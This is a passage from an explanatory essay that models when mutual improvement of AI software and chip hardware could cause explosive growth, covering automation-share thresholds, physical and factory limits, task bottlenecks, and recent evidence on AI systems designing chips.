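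If hardware keeps doubling at a steady rate, each doubling eventually leads to φS/βS doublings of software. In the same way, each doubling of software eventually leads to φH/βH doublings of hardware. Growth explodes if a doubling that goes all the way round the loop comes back as more than one doubling, which means that (φS/βS) × (φH/βH) must be above 1. This is the same as:

βS × βH < φS × φH

Suppose both βs are 0.5 and both φs are 0.6. On fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes 41% longer than the last, so progress fizzles. With the λ and α of the earlier examples, this corresponds to an r of about 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. But software and hardware together explode, because the product of the φs (0.36) is greater than the product of the βs (0.25).

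The table shows how many months each doubling of software takes if both technologies start out doubling once a year:

| Doubling of software | Hardware fixed | Hardware doubles every year regardless of AI | Software and hardware improve each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Second | 20.3 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Third | 28.7 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Fourth | 40.6 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| In the long run | Keeps lengthening | 10 | Falls to zero after 14.4 years |

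For the first few years, the explosion looks almost the same as it would with steady hardware growth. Even the fourth doubling of software is only about a month shorter. But by the time software has doubled 20 times, almost 11 years after the start, the next doubling takes less than three months.

The middle column is the case from the earlier sections, in which φH is zero because AI does not affect hardware. This makes the product on the right-hand side zero, so an explosion occurs only if software can explode alone.

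### When AI does only part of the research

The full model also covers partial automation, research in other fields and the production of ordinary goods. In this model, an explosion occurs when technological and economic feedback together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

For software and hardware research alone, the condition is:

fS/βS + fH/βH > 1

Here fS and fH are the shares of software and hardware research that AI does, and the βs now measure the full difficulty, before subtracting any help. The calibration sets βS at about 1 and βH at 0.2, so hardware has been far easier to keep improving. Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research, humans do the rest, and total AI labour grows by 10%. The input to hardware research then grows by about 2%. With βH at 0.2, that is enough to improve hardware by 10%, which increases AI labour by another 10%, so growth is just on the edge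 of exploding.

The same calculation gives the threshold for each kind of automation:

| Where AI does research or other work | Left side of the condition | Share AI must do for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Everywhere in the economy | About 7.7f | 13% |

If AI does all software research and nothing else, r is 1, and each 1% of hardware research adds as much to the left side of the condition as 5% of software research. If AI does all of both kinds of research, the condition becomes the rule of adding the two technologies' r values, because r is 1/β for each technology.

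In the economic feedback in the last row, a more productive economy can spend more on chips and research, which make it more productive still. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that if a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner could use the profit to buy more chips. Leading AI companies have been increasing their revenue four- to fivefold a year, slightly faster than their computing power.

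Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simulation based on recent trends, assuming that AI does all of software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years. Software research contributes 1 to the left side of the condition, hardware research 0.25, and the rest of the economy a little under 0.1, for a total of about 1.3.

Software research is already exactly at the threshold in this calibration, so almost any help from other sectors is enough to cause an explosion. But with the other sectors contributing a third, an explosion would still occur if r for software were as low as about two-thirds. If r were 0.5, AI would have to do about 7.5% of the work in other sectors instead of 5%.

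### How far past hardware progress depended on research

The thresholds for hardware are low because computer chips have improved exceptionally fast. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that research effort on semiconductors has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. Over roughly the same period, the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold, according to 80,000 Hours. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for 4.2 doublings of research effort, which gives an r of nearly 5 and a βH of about 0.2.

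The calculation attributes all of the progress to research. MIT Sloan quotes the paper as attributing the constant growth in chip density "only" to a massive increase in research, while 80,000 Hours also credits economies of scale. The calculation measures effort as research and development spending by Intel, other chip companies and equipment makers, as the blog Soft Machines explains in *Eroom's law strikes again*. It therefore leaves out spending on ever larger factories. Estimates of r for software that ignore new chips have a similar problem.

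If economies of scale accounted for half of the 20 doublings, βH would be about 0.4. AI would then have to do 40% of hardware research to cause an explosion through hardware research alone, or 29% of both software and hardware research to cause one through the two together. AI could still benefit from economies of scale, but only by expanding production, which would take longer.

The thresholds are also shares of all research inputs, including physical experiments. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, AI has to do a third of the thinking to do 20% of hardware research. AI that could not run physical experiments could do at most 60% of the research. That would be enough for an explosion if βH is 0.4, but not if βH is much above 0.6, unless software research also contributed.

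### Physical limits, factories and bottlenecks

Chips cannot keep improving forever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about 100-fold, or fewer than seven doublings. Other technologies might allow a millionfold improvement before chips reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary irreversible computation must use. In the example with both βs at 0.5, chips would reach the 100-fold limit after about five years, when software and hardware were improving only about 60% faster than at the start. A millionfold improvement would take almost 11 years and leave them improving four times as fast as at the start. Without a new kind of chip, the chip-technology loop could therefore stall well before it sped up progress dramatically.

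Factories could still keep making more chips. Once robots can build other robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, so r is at least about 1 unless raw materials become harder to obtain. Better robots would raise r further. But the condition for an explosion does not depend on how long each round of the loop takes, and building a factory takes years, so growth could comfortably meet the condition and still be slow for a decade.

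AI might shorten these delays. Trammell suggests that better tools and robots might make redesigning and rebuilding a factory much faster than it is today. A fruit fly population can double in a few days, and each new fly has a brain, so physics does not seem to rule out very rapid growth in computing power. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows whether machines that can run them could replicate as quickly.

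A harder problem is that the low thresholds assume AI labour on some tasks can make up for a shortage of labour on others. In Tadepalli's task model, with σ at 0.61, AI that did 20% of hardware research tasks would produce a one-time gain rather than an explosion, raising research output to at most 1.8 times what humans would achieve alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This is a reasonable answer, but it means forecasting when AI first reaches 13% or 20% is not enough, because AI would have to keep taking over more of the work. In hardware, that would eventually include physical experiments, factory maintenance and other work that requires robots.

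The economic feedback has a similar bottleneck. 80,000 Hours points out that without robots, disembodied intelligence would eventually become so plentiful that another chip would earn less than it cost, leaving companies little reason to buy more.

### AI in chip design

AI has already made some chip-design work much faster. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuit components. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, but an AI system now does it overnight on a single chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says that AI has also produced bizarre-looking circuits that are 20% or 30% better than human designs. But checking that a whole design works is still slow, and Dally thinks AI is a long way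 from designing a chip without human help.

Better hardware also speeds up this work directly. Nvidia now runs its engineers' design software on its new Vera processors, which made two tools for checking designs about 1.5 times as fast, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to *tape-out*, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. A new chip of this kind usually takes one and a half to two years to design, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own models sped up parts of the work, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to AI. OpenAI's partner Broadcom also saves time by reusing parts of earlier designs, and Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out.

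Jalapeño also shows that much of the delay comes after design. OpenAI presented working samples in June 2026 and planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Even if AI had designed the chip in a day, testing, manufacturing and installation would still have taken about six months.

The start-up Verkor has gone furthest towards removing humans from the design process. In March 2026, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that Verkor's AI agent had turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel one from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described a version that could handle tasks 80 times as large. Starting from a research paper and about a page of instructions, it designed a chip component for running language models in 80 hours. The team fitted the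 design onto a reprogrammable chip but did not manufacture it. The same paper estimates that taking a new commercial chip to tape-out costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months.

AI agents usually fail independent tests of chip design. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 design tasks, each running from a written specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of their final digital designs and 35% of their analog designs met all the requirements. The agents had trouble predicting how a change at one stage would affect the others, and sometimes lost a working design while trying to improve it. On a harder test from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the top agent, based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*).

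None of these figures directly measures fH, the share of hardware research that AI does. When an overnight run replaces 80 months of engineering work, the remaining tasks take up more of the engineers' time. The evidence also covers only chip design. Much of the past progress in chips came from making transistors smaller, which depends on physics, chemistry and expensive machines at companies such as TSMC and ASML. AI could plausibly do a fifth of chip design work soon while still doing far less than a fifth of hardware research as a whole.

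### After a software explosion fizzles

In the earlier example with r at 0.6 and hardware tripling every year, the pace of software progress falls from 32 doublings a year to about 5.4 after three years. By then, AI would be far better than when it automated AI research, and companies could use it to work on chips.

The table shows how the pace of software would respond if hardware growth changed at that point:

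| Growth of the chip stock from the fourth year on | Software doublings a year, one year later | Two years later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.2 | Falls towards 0 |
| 3-fold a year, as before | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.75 |
| 5-fold a year | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 9-fold a year | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Faster hardware growth makes software progress accelerate again, but over years rather than weeks, and the pace stays far below its starting level of 32 doublings a year. Software progress would reach that level again and pass it only if hardware growth kept rising.

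In the example, each doubling of hardware eventually leads to three doublings of software, so growth explodes if each doubling of software leads to more than a third of a doubling of hardware. For that to happen, AI would have to do a little over 5% of hardware research if βH is 0.2, or a little over 10% if βH is 0.4. These shares are low partly because AI labour in the example is growing so quickly. They hold only if better chip technology increases the chip stock immediately and bottleneck tasks don't slow progress.

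The required share rises as software approaches its limits and responds less to new chips. With βH at 0.2, the required share is about 9% once r for software has fallen to 0.4, and 20% once software cannot improve at all. Hardware would then have to sustain the explosion alone, by running more AI systems and training larger ones.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider it fairly plausible that progress will be "bumpy", with a rapid software explosion that slows down after improving software about a thousandfold. Explosions driven by chip technology or chip production then follow, starting rather slowly and eventually becoming extremely fast. In their "gradual" scenario, there is no software explosion, and AI progress accelerates only once software, chip technology and chip production all improve together. 80,000 Hours reports that people who expect hardware and robots to matter most typically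 think the acceleration will take 5 to 20 years.

A slow restart would also involve many more organisations. A company with enough chips could have a software explosion in its own data centres, but an explosion driven by chip technology would depend on the semiconductor industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it also required new factories, mines and power stations, countries that can build these quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, could play a large part.
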